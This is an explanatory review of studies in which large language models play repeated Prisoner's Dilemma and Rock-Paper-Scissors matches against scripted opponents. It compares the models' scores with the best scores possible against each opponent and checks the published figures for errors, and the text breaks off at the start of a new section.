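# How large language models play repeated games against scripted opponents, and which prompting methods help

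## The games, the scripted opponents and what a perfect player would score

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can play a simple game if someone describes the rules in text and asks for a move. Researchers use such games to test whether a model adapts to its opponent. One of the simplest tests is a 100-round match of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a program that always plays Rock. After a few rounds, a perfect player would notice the pattern and play Paper for the rest of the match, scoring nearly 100 points. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran this match with common open-source models, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 family of 2023. The models chose Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often, so their wins and losses canceled out and they scored roughly zero.

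A scripted opponent picks its moves by a fixed rule, which may react to past moves but never changes. A player who works out the rule can earn a known maximum, so testers can compare every score with that maximum. A match between two LLMs has no such maximum, because what one can earn depends on how the other adapts.

### Best response, equilibrium and regret

A game assigns each player a payoff, a number of points, for every combination of moves. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round and can see what happened earlier. A player's total is the sum of their payoffs over all rounds. Riemer and colleagues took their prompts from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, in which Akata, Schulz and colleagues had LLMs play two-move games against each other, against simple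 human-like strategies and against people. Those matches were a tenth as long as Riemer's.

A best response is the move or strategy that earns the most against what the opponent is doing, such as Paper against an opponent who always plays Rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-Paper-Scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

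Suppose the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities qR, qP and qS. On average, Rock then earns qS − qP, Paper earns qR − qS and Scissors earns qP − qR. The equilibrium strategy, which mixes the three moves equally, earns a third of the sum of these amounts, and that sum is zero whatever the probabilities are. A player who uses it therefore neither loses nor wins on average, whoever the opponent is. Over 100 rounds against constant Rock, this player expects 0 points, while a player who always chooses Paper gets 100. As Riemer and colleagues point out, the equilibrium strategy is the best one for the worst possible opponent, and a program that only plays Rock is a much weaker opponent than that. To do better than the equilibrium payoff, a player has to give up the even mix and exploit the opponent by using some regularity in its play.

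Regret measures how many more points a player could have earned. For a match of T rounds, Riemer and colleagues define it as the sum over all rounds of r\*(t) − r(t), where r(t) is what the player earned in round t and r\*(t) is what the best strategy against that opponent would have earned. Dividing by T gives regret per round. A player that chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability has an expected regret of 1.0 per round against an opponent that always plays Rock.

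A player that guesses its opponent's strategy without watching again averages a regret of 1.0 per round. Suppose the opponent always repeats one move, which is equally likely to be any of the three, and the player always plays the move that beats one of them, chosen blindly. The player is equally likely to win every round, tie every round or lose every round, with a regret per round of 0, 1 or 2. A player with an average regret of 1.0 has therefore gained nothing from seeing the opponent's moves. Some regret is unavoidable, because the player must first find out what it is facing, but it can be small. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues ran a simple learning program that kept a table of past results. Its regret was 0.083 per round over 100 rounds, or about eight points in the whole match.

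The Prisoner's Dilemma has a different structure, in that one of its two moves is better whatever the other player does. Each player either cooperates or defects. In the version that Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave to their models, two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 1. Write p for the probability that the player cooperates and q for the probability that the opponent does. The player's expected payoff in a round is

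4pq + 1·p(1 − q) + 6·(1 − p)q + 2·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 − p + 4q − pq.

Raising p always lowers this amount, by 1 + q for each unit of p, so defection is the best reply to cooperation and to defection alike. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would earn twice as much by cooperating. (Georgousis and colleagues print the simplified formula as 2 + p + 4q − 3pq. That cannot be right, since it gives a lone cooperator 3 points where their own payoffs give 1. The slip has no visible effect on their scores, which fit the payoffs.)

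When the opponent reacts to earlier moves, each move earns points now and also affects what the opponent does next, so playing the best reply in each round may not be the best strategy for the match. Regret accounts for this because it is defined relative to the best strategy over all T rounds.

### How Georgousis and colleagues set up their matches

The fullest set of matches between LLMs and scripted opponents comes from this 2026 study. It covers eight model variants: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without "thinking" (a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers); DeepSeek R1; Meta's Llama 3.3 70B; and the July 2024 version of Mistral Large. The results describe models from 2024 and 2025.

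A match lasts 16 rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 24 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Before every move, the model receives the full history of moves and payoffs, with the opponent's last move stated separately. The printed instructions do not include the number of rounds. Georgousis and colleagues also had each model play against copies of itself, and they repeated everything in changed-rule games, with renamed moves, different payoffs, or both.

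Each game has four scripted opponents. The equilibrium player follows the one-round Nash equilibrium, so it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chooses each move with equal probability in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The cycle player repeats a fixed sequence, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma alternates between defecting and cooperating. The last-move player plays the best reply to the model's previous move, and the frequency player plays the best reply to the move the model has chosen most often so far.

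Georgousis and colleagues call the last-move player "tit-for-tat", but it plays the best reply to the other player's previous move, whereas classical tit-for-tat copies that move and so rewards cooperation with cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either move, so once the script has a move to answer, it defects for the rest of the match. Against classical tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating, a player who cooperates throughout earns 16 × 4 = 64 points and a player who defects throughout earns 6 + 15 × 2 = 36. Against the script in this study, cooperating throughout earns at most 19. A low rate of cooperation against it is therefore correct play, and we can't infer from it whether a model would cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

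There are four prompting methods. A zero-shot prompt gives the rules and the history and asks for a move. A chain-of-thought prompt also tells the model to analyse the opponent and think step by step before deciding. A persona prompt is meant to make one model weigh several viewpoints before it moves, though the version here only asks for "multiple possible strategies and perspectives" and names no characters to represent them. Self-consistency can be combined with any of these. The model answers the same prompt several times each round, three in the Prisoner's Dilemma and five in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the most common answer becomes its move. The answers can differ because the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was 0.7.

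### The score ceilings

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best strategy against both the constant defector and the cycle player is to defect in every round. Against the constant defector this earns 2 points a round, or 32 over 16 rounds. Against the cycle player, which defects half the time, it earns 6 in eight rounds and 2 in the other eight, or 64 in all. (Two models that cooperate throughout also earn 64 each, at 4 a round, but the match is a coincidence.) The lowest possible scores, which come from always cooperating, are 16 against the constant defector and 40 against the cycle player. Each round of cooperation earns 1 point less than defection would if the opponent defects and 2 less if it cooperates, so a total of 30 against the constant defector means two rounds of cooperation and fourteen of defection.

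The maximum score against the last-move and frequency players is 32 or 36, depending on their opening move. They have nothing to reply to in the first round, and what they do then seems to vary. Several published averages against them are above 32, and a few are exactly 36, which is 6 + 15 × 2 and requires the script to open by cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 35.2 against the frequency player, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Four matches at 36 and one at 32 would give these figures. A model that averages 32 against either script may therefore have played perfectly or may have missed a few points.

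In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who wins every round earns 24, but nobody can count on doing that against the cycle player without knowing the sequence in advance. If the sequence is three moves long, a player who watches it once breaks even on average over those three rounds, then wins the remaining 21 by answering it correctly. A realistic target is therefore about 21.

Beating the last-move player takes one more step of reasoning, because the script's next move depends on the player's last one. After the player's Rock, the script plays Paper, which loses to Scissors. After Scissors it plays Rock, which loses to Paper, and after Paper it plays Scissors, which loses to Rock. A player who cycles through Rock, Scissors and Paper in that order wins every round from the second onward, for 23 points plus the result of the blind first round, or between 22 and 24 in total. The same kind of reasoning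 can beat the frequency player, but the player has to count its own moves and, to win every round, also know how the script breaks ties for the most frequent move.

Every strategy has an expected score of zero against the equilibrium player, but actual totals vary by chance. Each round is won, lost or tied with equal probability, so its score has a variance of 2/3. Over 24 rounds the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4 points, so a total of 5 or 6 in a single match is within the ordinary range of luck.

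| Scripted opponent | Name in Georgousis and colleagues | Best total, Prisoner's Dilemma (16 rounds) | Best total, Rock-Paper-Scissors (24 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | SREP | 32 | 0 on average |
| Cycle player | PP | 64 | 24 (about 21 if the player must first see the cycle) |
| Last-move player | TFT | 32 or 36 | 22 to 24 |
| Frequency player | MF or AP | 32 or 36 | up to 24 |

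One of the changed-rule games has a higher maximum score because it triples the payoff when Paper meets Rock, so Paper wins 3 and Rock loses 3. The other payoffs are unchanged. An opponent whose cycle uses the three moves equally often plays each one eight times in 24 rounds. A perfect player scores 3 each time it beats Rock and 1 each time it beats Paper or Scissors, for a total of 8 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 40.

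### Limits of the design

The Prisoner's Dilemma half of the study is a weak test of adaptation because constant defection is the best strategy against all four scripts, and three of the four play identically after the first round. A model that defects from habit, ignoring the history, gets every maximum score in that column of the table, so high scores there cannot show that a model has worked out anything about its opponent.

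The same problem affects a measure that Georgousis and colleagues call opponent comprehension, the round by which the model has understood the other player's strategy, which they infer from the moves. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, under a chain-of-thought prompt, defected in every round against the cycle player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its opponent comprehension value was exactly 1.0, which would mean that it understood an alternating pattern in the first round, before the pattern could be seen. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, however, no single move is best against every other move, so a model must respond to what it sees, or be very lucky, to score highly against the cycle, last-move or frequency player.

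Each pairing also ran only five times, or twice with self-consistency. The small number of matches often matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because many models play the same way every time, but it matters a great deal in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a zero-shot prompt averaged 6.0 points against the cycle player, with a standard deviation of 10.1. With five matches, a conventional 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about −6.5 to 18.5, or from losing slightly to playing almost perfectly. With two matches and the same spread, the interval is about seven times as wide. A difference of a few points between prompts in this game is therefore not evidence on its own that one prompt is better, though a pattern that recurs across several models may be.

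The zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts are also less distinct than they seem. The zero-shot template ends with the words "Output only your final action", but the general instructions in every prompt allow an optional explanation before the move and include the tip "Try to formulate a strategy by reasoning on the provided information." Some zero-shot players may therefore have reasoned in writing, so the comparison may understate the effect of explicitly telling a model to reason when it would otherwise give only its answer.

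Georgousis and colleagues report a maximum of 50 output tokens for all models. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit is about 35 or 40 English words. That is hardly enough for step-by-step analysis and far too little for DeepSeek R1 or the thinking versions of Claude, which normally reason at length before they answer. The study's figures for points earned per thousand tokens also fit badly with the cap. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they imply about 160 tokens a round with the zero-shot prompt and 330 with chain-of-thought. It is unclear which tokens were counted, and some may be input. Still, the two templates differ by only about a dozen words, so the model probably wrote most of the extra text. The most likely explanation is that the cap applied only to a final step in which the model states its move, since Georgousis and colleagues mention extracting the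 move "after reasoning". If the cap applied to the whole answer, their chain-of-thought results would come from reasoning two or three sentences long, and would be weak evidence of what longer reasoning can do.

Two of the tables for the changed-rule versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma seem to have each other's captions. One is captioned as having new move names but the old payoffs, yet it shows pairs of models scoring 96 each, or 6 points a round. The old payoffs make that impossible, because mutual cooperation pays 4. Mutual cooperation pays 6 in the Stag Hunt, the game that Georgousis and colleagues used for their changed payoffs. The other table is captioned as combining new names with Stag Hunt payoffs, but its cooperating pairs score 64 each, which is the old 4 points a round.

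## Prisoner's Dilemma matches against fixed strategies

Constant defection earns the maximum against all four scripts that Georgousis and colleagues used, so it helps to compare the reported scores with both the maximum and a low benchmark, such as the average score of a player that flips a coin every round. Against the constant defector, the coin-flipper cooperates in about eight of the 16 rounds and earns 1 point less each time than it would by defecting, for an average of 24 out of 32. Against the cycle player, cooperating loses it 1 point in about half of the eight rounds in which the script defects and 2 points in about half of the eight in which the script cooperates, for an average of 64 − 4 − 8 = 52 out of 64.

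### Scores under the zero-shot prompt

The table gives average totals in the unaltered game. The "comprehension round" is the opponent comprehension value that Georgousis and colleagues report for the cycle player. The last two rows are calculations.

| Player | Constant defector (best 32) | Cycle player (best 64) | Comprehension round, cycle player | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 64.0 |
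| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0 | 54.8 | 11.6 | 64.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 29.8 | 52.8 | 12.8 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4 | 55.8 | 12.0 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 63.4 | 1.2 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 64.0 |
| Mistral Large | 24.2 | 53.8 | 15.2 | 61.4 |
| Coin flip, on average | 24 | 52 | – | 52 |
| Always defect | 32 | 64 | 1 | 32 |

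Seven of the eight variants come within 2.4 points of the maximum against the constant defector. Mistral Large cooperates in about half the rounds and so scores what a coin flip would. The results are similar against the last-move and frequency players, which also defect from round 2 on, with Mistral Large averaging about 26 points and the other models between 29.8 and 35.8.

Most models score little better against the cycle player than they would by choosing moves with a coin flip. Georgousis and colleagues attribute scores from the mid-50s to the low 60s to models "exploiting the repeated D,C pattern once recognized", but six of the eight variants score between 52.0 and 55.8, at most four points above the coin-flip level. Only Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and DeepSeek R1 score clearly higher, and they do so by hardly ever cooperating.

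The other six cooperated with the cycle player in 40% to 50% of rounds. Five of them had almost stopped cooperating with the constant defector, so they don't choose at random against every opponent. The six probably cooperated this often with the cycle player because they answer cooperation with cooperation, which loses points against a script that doesn't react. If the cycle opens with a defection, a player who copies the script's previous move scores 56. A player who predicts the cycle perfectly and makes the same move as the script in each round scores only 8 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 48. A coin-flip player scores more than that, so a poor total against this script does not mean that a model missed the pattern.

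### What the comprehension measure records

Georgousis and colleagues define the comprehension round as the earliest round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in at least 90% of the remaining rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns less than its opponent only when it cooperates and the opponent defects. A player that always defects therefore has a comprehension round of 1 against every opponent, even if it never reads the history.

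Two players who always cooperate also pass from round 1, because they earn 4 points each in every round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 all have a value of exactly 1.0 against copies of themselves. Georgousis and colleagues interpret such values as "inference of cooperative intent", but a player that cooperated with everyone would get the same value.

Another problem is that the 10% allowance can hide a lapse. A model that cooperates with the constant defector once in 16 rounds still keeps level in 15 of them, or 94%, and passes from round 1. Two lapses lower the figure to 87.5%, which is too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored exactly 30 against the constant defector in all five matches, with a comprehension round of exactly 2, so it cooperated in round 1 and in one later round. The comprehension round would be 2 whether that later round was the second or the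 twelfth.

The player who predicts the cycle and matches each cooperation earns the same as the script in every round, so its comprehension round is 1, the best possible value. Yet it gives up 16 of the 64 available points, a regret of 1.0 per round. The measure can depart this far from good play because it compares a player's earnings with its opponent's rather than with what the player could have earned. In this game, it records roughly how soon a player stops cooperating with a defector.

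### Opponents that separate exploitation, cooperation and habit

A model can earn a high total by exploiting a script, sustaining cooperation or defecting out of habit. Testers can tell these apart by adding matches against a script that always cooperates and against classical tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The next table shows 16-round matches with the same payoffs.

| Behavior of the player | Constant defector | Cycle player | Unconditional cooperator | Classical tit-for-tat |
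|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 32 | 64 | 96 | 36 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 31 | 56 | 64 | 64 |
| Best response to each script | 32 | 64 | 96 | 66 |

(The 66 comes from cooperating for 15 rounds and defecting in the last, when the script can no longer answer. A player who doesn't know which round is last can count on only 64.)

The habitual defector matches the best response in the first three columns but scores 30 points less in the fourth. To exploit in the full sense, a player has to defect against the unconditional cooperator but cooperate with tit-for-tat, though the two scripts look identical until somebody defects. The player can tell them apart by defecting once. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 1 point by doing this, since it gets 6 and then 1 instead of 4 in each round. It loses much more against grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and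 then defects forever. The player then loses 2 points in every later round, or 3 in the first of them if it returns to cooperation. Because of this risk, a cautious player might reasonably never test its opponent.

### Grudges in older models

In 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 10-round matches against three scripts: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with the third script after its one defection. Changing the order and names of the options, or replacing points with dollars or coins, made no difference.

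Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving because it keeps defecting after the other player defects once. But this also earns the most points, since the script goes back to cooperating whatever GPT-4 does. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate from then on, it defected in all ten rounds. This is the clearest case of exploitation in the older work, although a habitual defector would have made the same moves. GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3 when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, which is evidence against pure habit.

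*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used much longer matches and opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. It tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 100-round matches, each repeated 100 times. The models' goal was to get the most points in the long run. Because a random opponent does not react to the model's moves, the best response is to defect in every round, however often the opponent cooperates.

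None of the three models did this across the board:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time. It then changed quickly, with the steepest rise between 60% and 70%.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, and it did not reach full cooperation with one that always cooperated.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did.

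Llama 3 did not exploit the opponent that always cooperates, even though that opponent is the easiest to exploit. This counts against Fontana and colleagues' description of the model as strategic and exploitative. Their statistical comparison with known strategies matches Llama 3 to grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects in every later round. That would explain why Llama 3 cooperates with this opponent but rarely with random ones. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects after about ten rounds on average, so a grim-trigger player cooperates for about ten rounds out of 100. Llama 3's low rate of cooperation comes from this permanent retaliation, and it earns well only because random opponents cannot retaliate.

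In the same study, Fontana and colleagues tested comprehension more directly by asking the models about the payoffs, the moves in particular rounds and the running totals. The models answered most questions correctly 80% to 100% of the time, though Llama 2 needed the prompt to supply the totals because it added them up badly. Correct answers show that a model can read the rules and the record, but not that it has worked out the opponent's strategy.

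Llama 2 played worse against a constant defector when its prompt included the full history than when it included only the last ten rounds. With the full history, it switched to defecting within five to ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. The amount of history did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 played. A 16-round match is too short to reveal a gradual return to cooperation like Llama 2's.

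### A tournament against 240 classical strategies

Robert Axelrod's tournaments in the early 1980s made tit-for-tat famous, and researchers have since collected hundreds of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) played language models against 240 of them. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing ran with 20 random seeds. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0.

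Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative scripts and moved toward defection against hostile ones, as a reciprocating player would. This suggests that they earned much of their total score by sustaining cooperation.

The headline result is weaker evidence because it counts wins rather than points. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, since it defects only after the opponent has, while a player that always defects can never score less than its opponent. Counting wins therefore favors frequent defection, and a player could win more matches than tit-for-tat while earning far fewer points. The prompt also tells the model that it is playing an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the model could recall standard advice about the game.

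Other parts of the paper are hard to use. The main text does not name the models, and it claims both that they adapt to a change of strategy at least as well as people and that they adapt worse. In the paper's table, the models did better, taking 3.7 rounds to recover from a switch, compared with 5.4 for ten human volunteers. But the same table lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed strategies, with cooperation in 81.4% of rounds. A player gets at most 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the highest possible average at that rate is 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37. Either the payoffs are not averages per round or one of the columns is wrong.

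### How the stated goal changes a model's strategy

A match shows how a model reacts only to the situations that come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this limit by asking each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, 50 times per situation. They used the same payoffs as the tournament and neutral labels, L for cooperation and R for defection. One can use the answers to calculate how a model would do against any script whose moves depend only on the previous round.

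The five models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. All kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. If the other player had just defected on them, all but Llama 3.3 always defected. They differed most when they had just defected on a cooperating player. Claude Sonnet 4 then cooperated in all 50 trials, Llama 3.3 in 49, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini 2.5 Pro in one and GPT-4o in none. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time, Llama 3.3 28 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 times and GPT-4o never.

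Claude Sonnet 4's answers form a strategy known as Forgiver, which cooperates unless the other player has just defected on its cooperation. Against a constant defector, Forgiver alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and defecting, which earns it 1, while the defector earns 5 and then 1. The defector's average of 3 equals the payoff for mutual cooperation, but its 5 comes first, so constant defection earns more than mutual cooperation if there is any chance that the match will end early. This is why Pal and colleagues find that Forgiver is an equilibrium strategy in an endless game but not in one with a 1% chance of stopping after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 still used Forgiver when they raised that chance to 50%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as the expected match got shorter, as theory predicts.

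Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of round-robin tournaments among the five inferred strategies, under 15 variants of the game. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of them, or 11 if strategies did not play copies of themselves. Most of the strategies cooperate with cooperators, so Forgiver rarely faced an opponent that exploits it.

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed these strategies greatly. With "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger, and GPT-5 still cooperated sometimes. With "Think about fair outcomes", all five models played a strategy close to Forgiver.

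This matters for the scores in the first table because the prompt there includes a similar instruction, "Maximize your points and/or minimize your penalties." Under those payoffs, Forgiver would cooperate with the constant defector every other round and earn 24 points. Claude Sonnet 4 earned 31.4, and its thinking version defected in every round even with its own copy. The instruction is a likely cause, but it cannot be the only one, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with their copies throughout under the same instruction. Claude Sonnet 4's near-perfect defection in that study is weak evidence of how it plays when the prompt sets no such goal.

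### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, the newest from early 2026. The Prisoner's Dilemma was one of 38 games. Matches lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated that number and used random pairs of letters for the moves. The 13 scripts for this game included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and constant defection. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played the scripts and each other, with five matches per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the scripts, once each.

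Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not fully comparable because the two models met different opponents, and how often a reciprocating model cooperates depends on its opponent. Cooperation rates after an opponent cooperates or defects are more informative, but Affonso pools them over ten cooperation games, some of which are not Prisoner's Dilemmas.

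| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano comes closest to playing purely from habit, defecting almost regardless of what the opponent has done. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3 models reciprocate. These newer models rarely cooperate after a defection, so they would lose few points to a constant defector and don't need a habit of defecting to score well against one.

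Cooperation has not consistently risen or fallen in newer models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and its cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time. Defection rises from 49.7% for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company switching from the first to the second would find that the new model defects 33 times as often.

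The last round helps distinguish reciprocating models from one another. Defection always scores higher there because the opponent can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of matches through round 9 and in none in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Pal and colleagues found a similar split when their five models played each other in matches known to last ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match, and the other four models never defected.

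Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but grants that they may just not reason backward from the end of the game. Claude Sonnet 4 switched to defection after one sentence was added to its prompt, which suggests that cooperation, at least in that model, is a default that the prompt can override. Affonso also planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so it is unclear how much the newer models' cooperation rates depend on the prompt.

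Under the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the final round matters much less than the other nine. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout scores 30 points, defecting only in round 10 scores 32, and constant defection scores 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection scores highest with 50, while the other two strategies still score 30 and 32. To do well against both scripts, a model would have to test its opponent early and act on the result. Affonso reports cooperation rates in the main text rather than points against each script, so we cannot tell from those results whether any of the 25 models did this.

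## Rock-Paper-Scissors matches against predictable players

On average, the best language models of 2025 win more rounds than people against predictable Rock-Paper-Scissors opponents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had played 300-round matches against the same 15 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 had higher win rates than the people and came close to the best possible rate sooner. Earlier models did much worse, and some of their high scores probably came from habits that happened to suit the opponent.

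Rock-Paper-Scissors tests exploitation better than the Prisoner's Dilemma because no move is good in itself, so there is no equivalent of constant defection that wins against every script. A player can expect a positive total only if its moves fit the script's pattern, whether it has worked out the pattern or is just lucky.

### People and newer models against the same scripts

The human matches come from a 2024 study by the psychologists Brockbank and Vul. Seven of their scripts follow a set rule in 90% of rounds. Four use only one earlier move. For example, one copies the player's last move, and another plays the move that beats its own last move. Two use the result of the last round. One of these repeats its move after a win. After a loss it switches to the move that beats its last one, and after a tie it switches to the move that loses to its last one. The hardest script uses both the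 last result and how it changed its own move the time before. A player who knows the rule can win about 90% of rounds, while a random player wins a third.

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates for the 218 people who faced these seven scripts. People won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds against the four simplest scripts, and 41.3% and 39.7% against the two that react to the last result. They won 34.1% against the hardest, no better than chance.

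Wang and colleagues had each model play 20 matches against every script. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 outperformed people by the most against the scripts that react to the last result. Like people, they could not exploit the hardest script. People eventually reached a win rate similar to that of the stronger models, so the models' lead came largely from finding the pattern earlier. The comparison is with average players, and Wang and colleagues expect experts would do better.

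The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long history. Llama 2 had a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it drifted back to cooperating with an opponent that always defected when it could see the whole match.

Older models were far weaker. When Cross and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a move without any reasoning, it did better than chance against only one of the seven scripts, the one that copies the player's last move. The models that Wang and colleagues tested can reason before they answer, so the difference could come from the reasoning, the newer models, or both.

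To explain the models' lead, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find short programs that predict each player's moves. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move. The Gemini programs keep separate counts for each previous move, and the GPT 5.1 program keeps even more detailed counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that this more detailed tracking of the opponent explains the models' higher win rates.

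The difference in opponent records is not enough to explain why Gemini did better against the scripts that react to the last result. That result depends on both players' moves, so counts based on one previous move cannot capture such a rule. But the program for people also records how well each move has done after each of the nine possible pairs of last moves, which is enough information to beat these scripts. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses, not as descriptions of how the models decide.

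### Zero-shot scores over 24 rounds

Georgousis and colleagues ran much shorter matches with older models. The table gives average totals under the normal rules with a zero-shot prompt, followed by the standard deviation over five matches.

| Model | Equilibrium player | Cycle player | Last-move player | Frequency player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −0.4 ± 3.3 | 6.0 ± 10.1 | 16.6 ± 6.9 | 11.2 ± 6.4 |
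| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.0 ± 5.0 | 13.6 ± 12.5 | 4.8 ± 7.1 | 8.8 ± 2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | −0.6 ± 3.6 | 19.6 ± 1.9 | 17.6 ± 4.0 | 7.6 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4 ± 1.9 | 18.2 ± 8.0 | 9.2 ± 8.4 | 10.6 ± 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 1.0 ± 6.2 | 19.2 ± 4.0 | 15.0 ± 10.6 | 11.8 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.8 ± 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.9 | 14.6 ± 3.8 | 6.8 ± 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.0 ± 4.7 | 14.8 ± 12.6 | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 6.6 ± 2.1 |
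| Mistral Large | 0.8 ± 5.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 0.8 ± 0.8 | 5.4 ± 3.6 |
| Realistic best | 0 | about 21 | 22 to 24 | up to 24 |

Scores against the equilibrium player are close to zero, as expected, and the eight averages sum to zero. Against the frequency player, every model has a positive average total, but none scores more than about half the maximum. The models differ much more against the other two scripts.

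The two thinking versions of Claude come close to the realistic best of 21 against the cycle player. DeepSeek R1 averages only 5.8 with a small spread, so it consistently misses most of the available points.

Several other models' scores vary widely from match to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking averages 13.6 against the cycle player, with a standard deviation of 12.5, about three times that of random play, so some of its matches must have gone very well and others badly.

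Georgousis and colleagues write that the stronger Claude models gain most against the cycle player and that Mistral Large does worse. However, with the zero-shot prompt, Mistral Large has the highest average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly the lowest.

### High scores without working out the pattern

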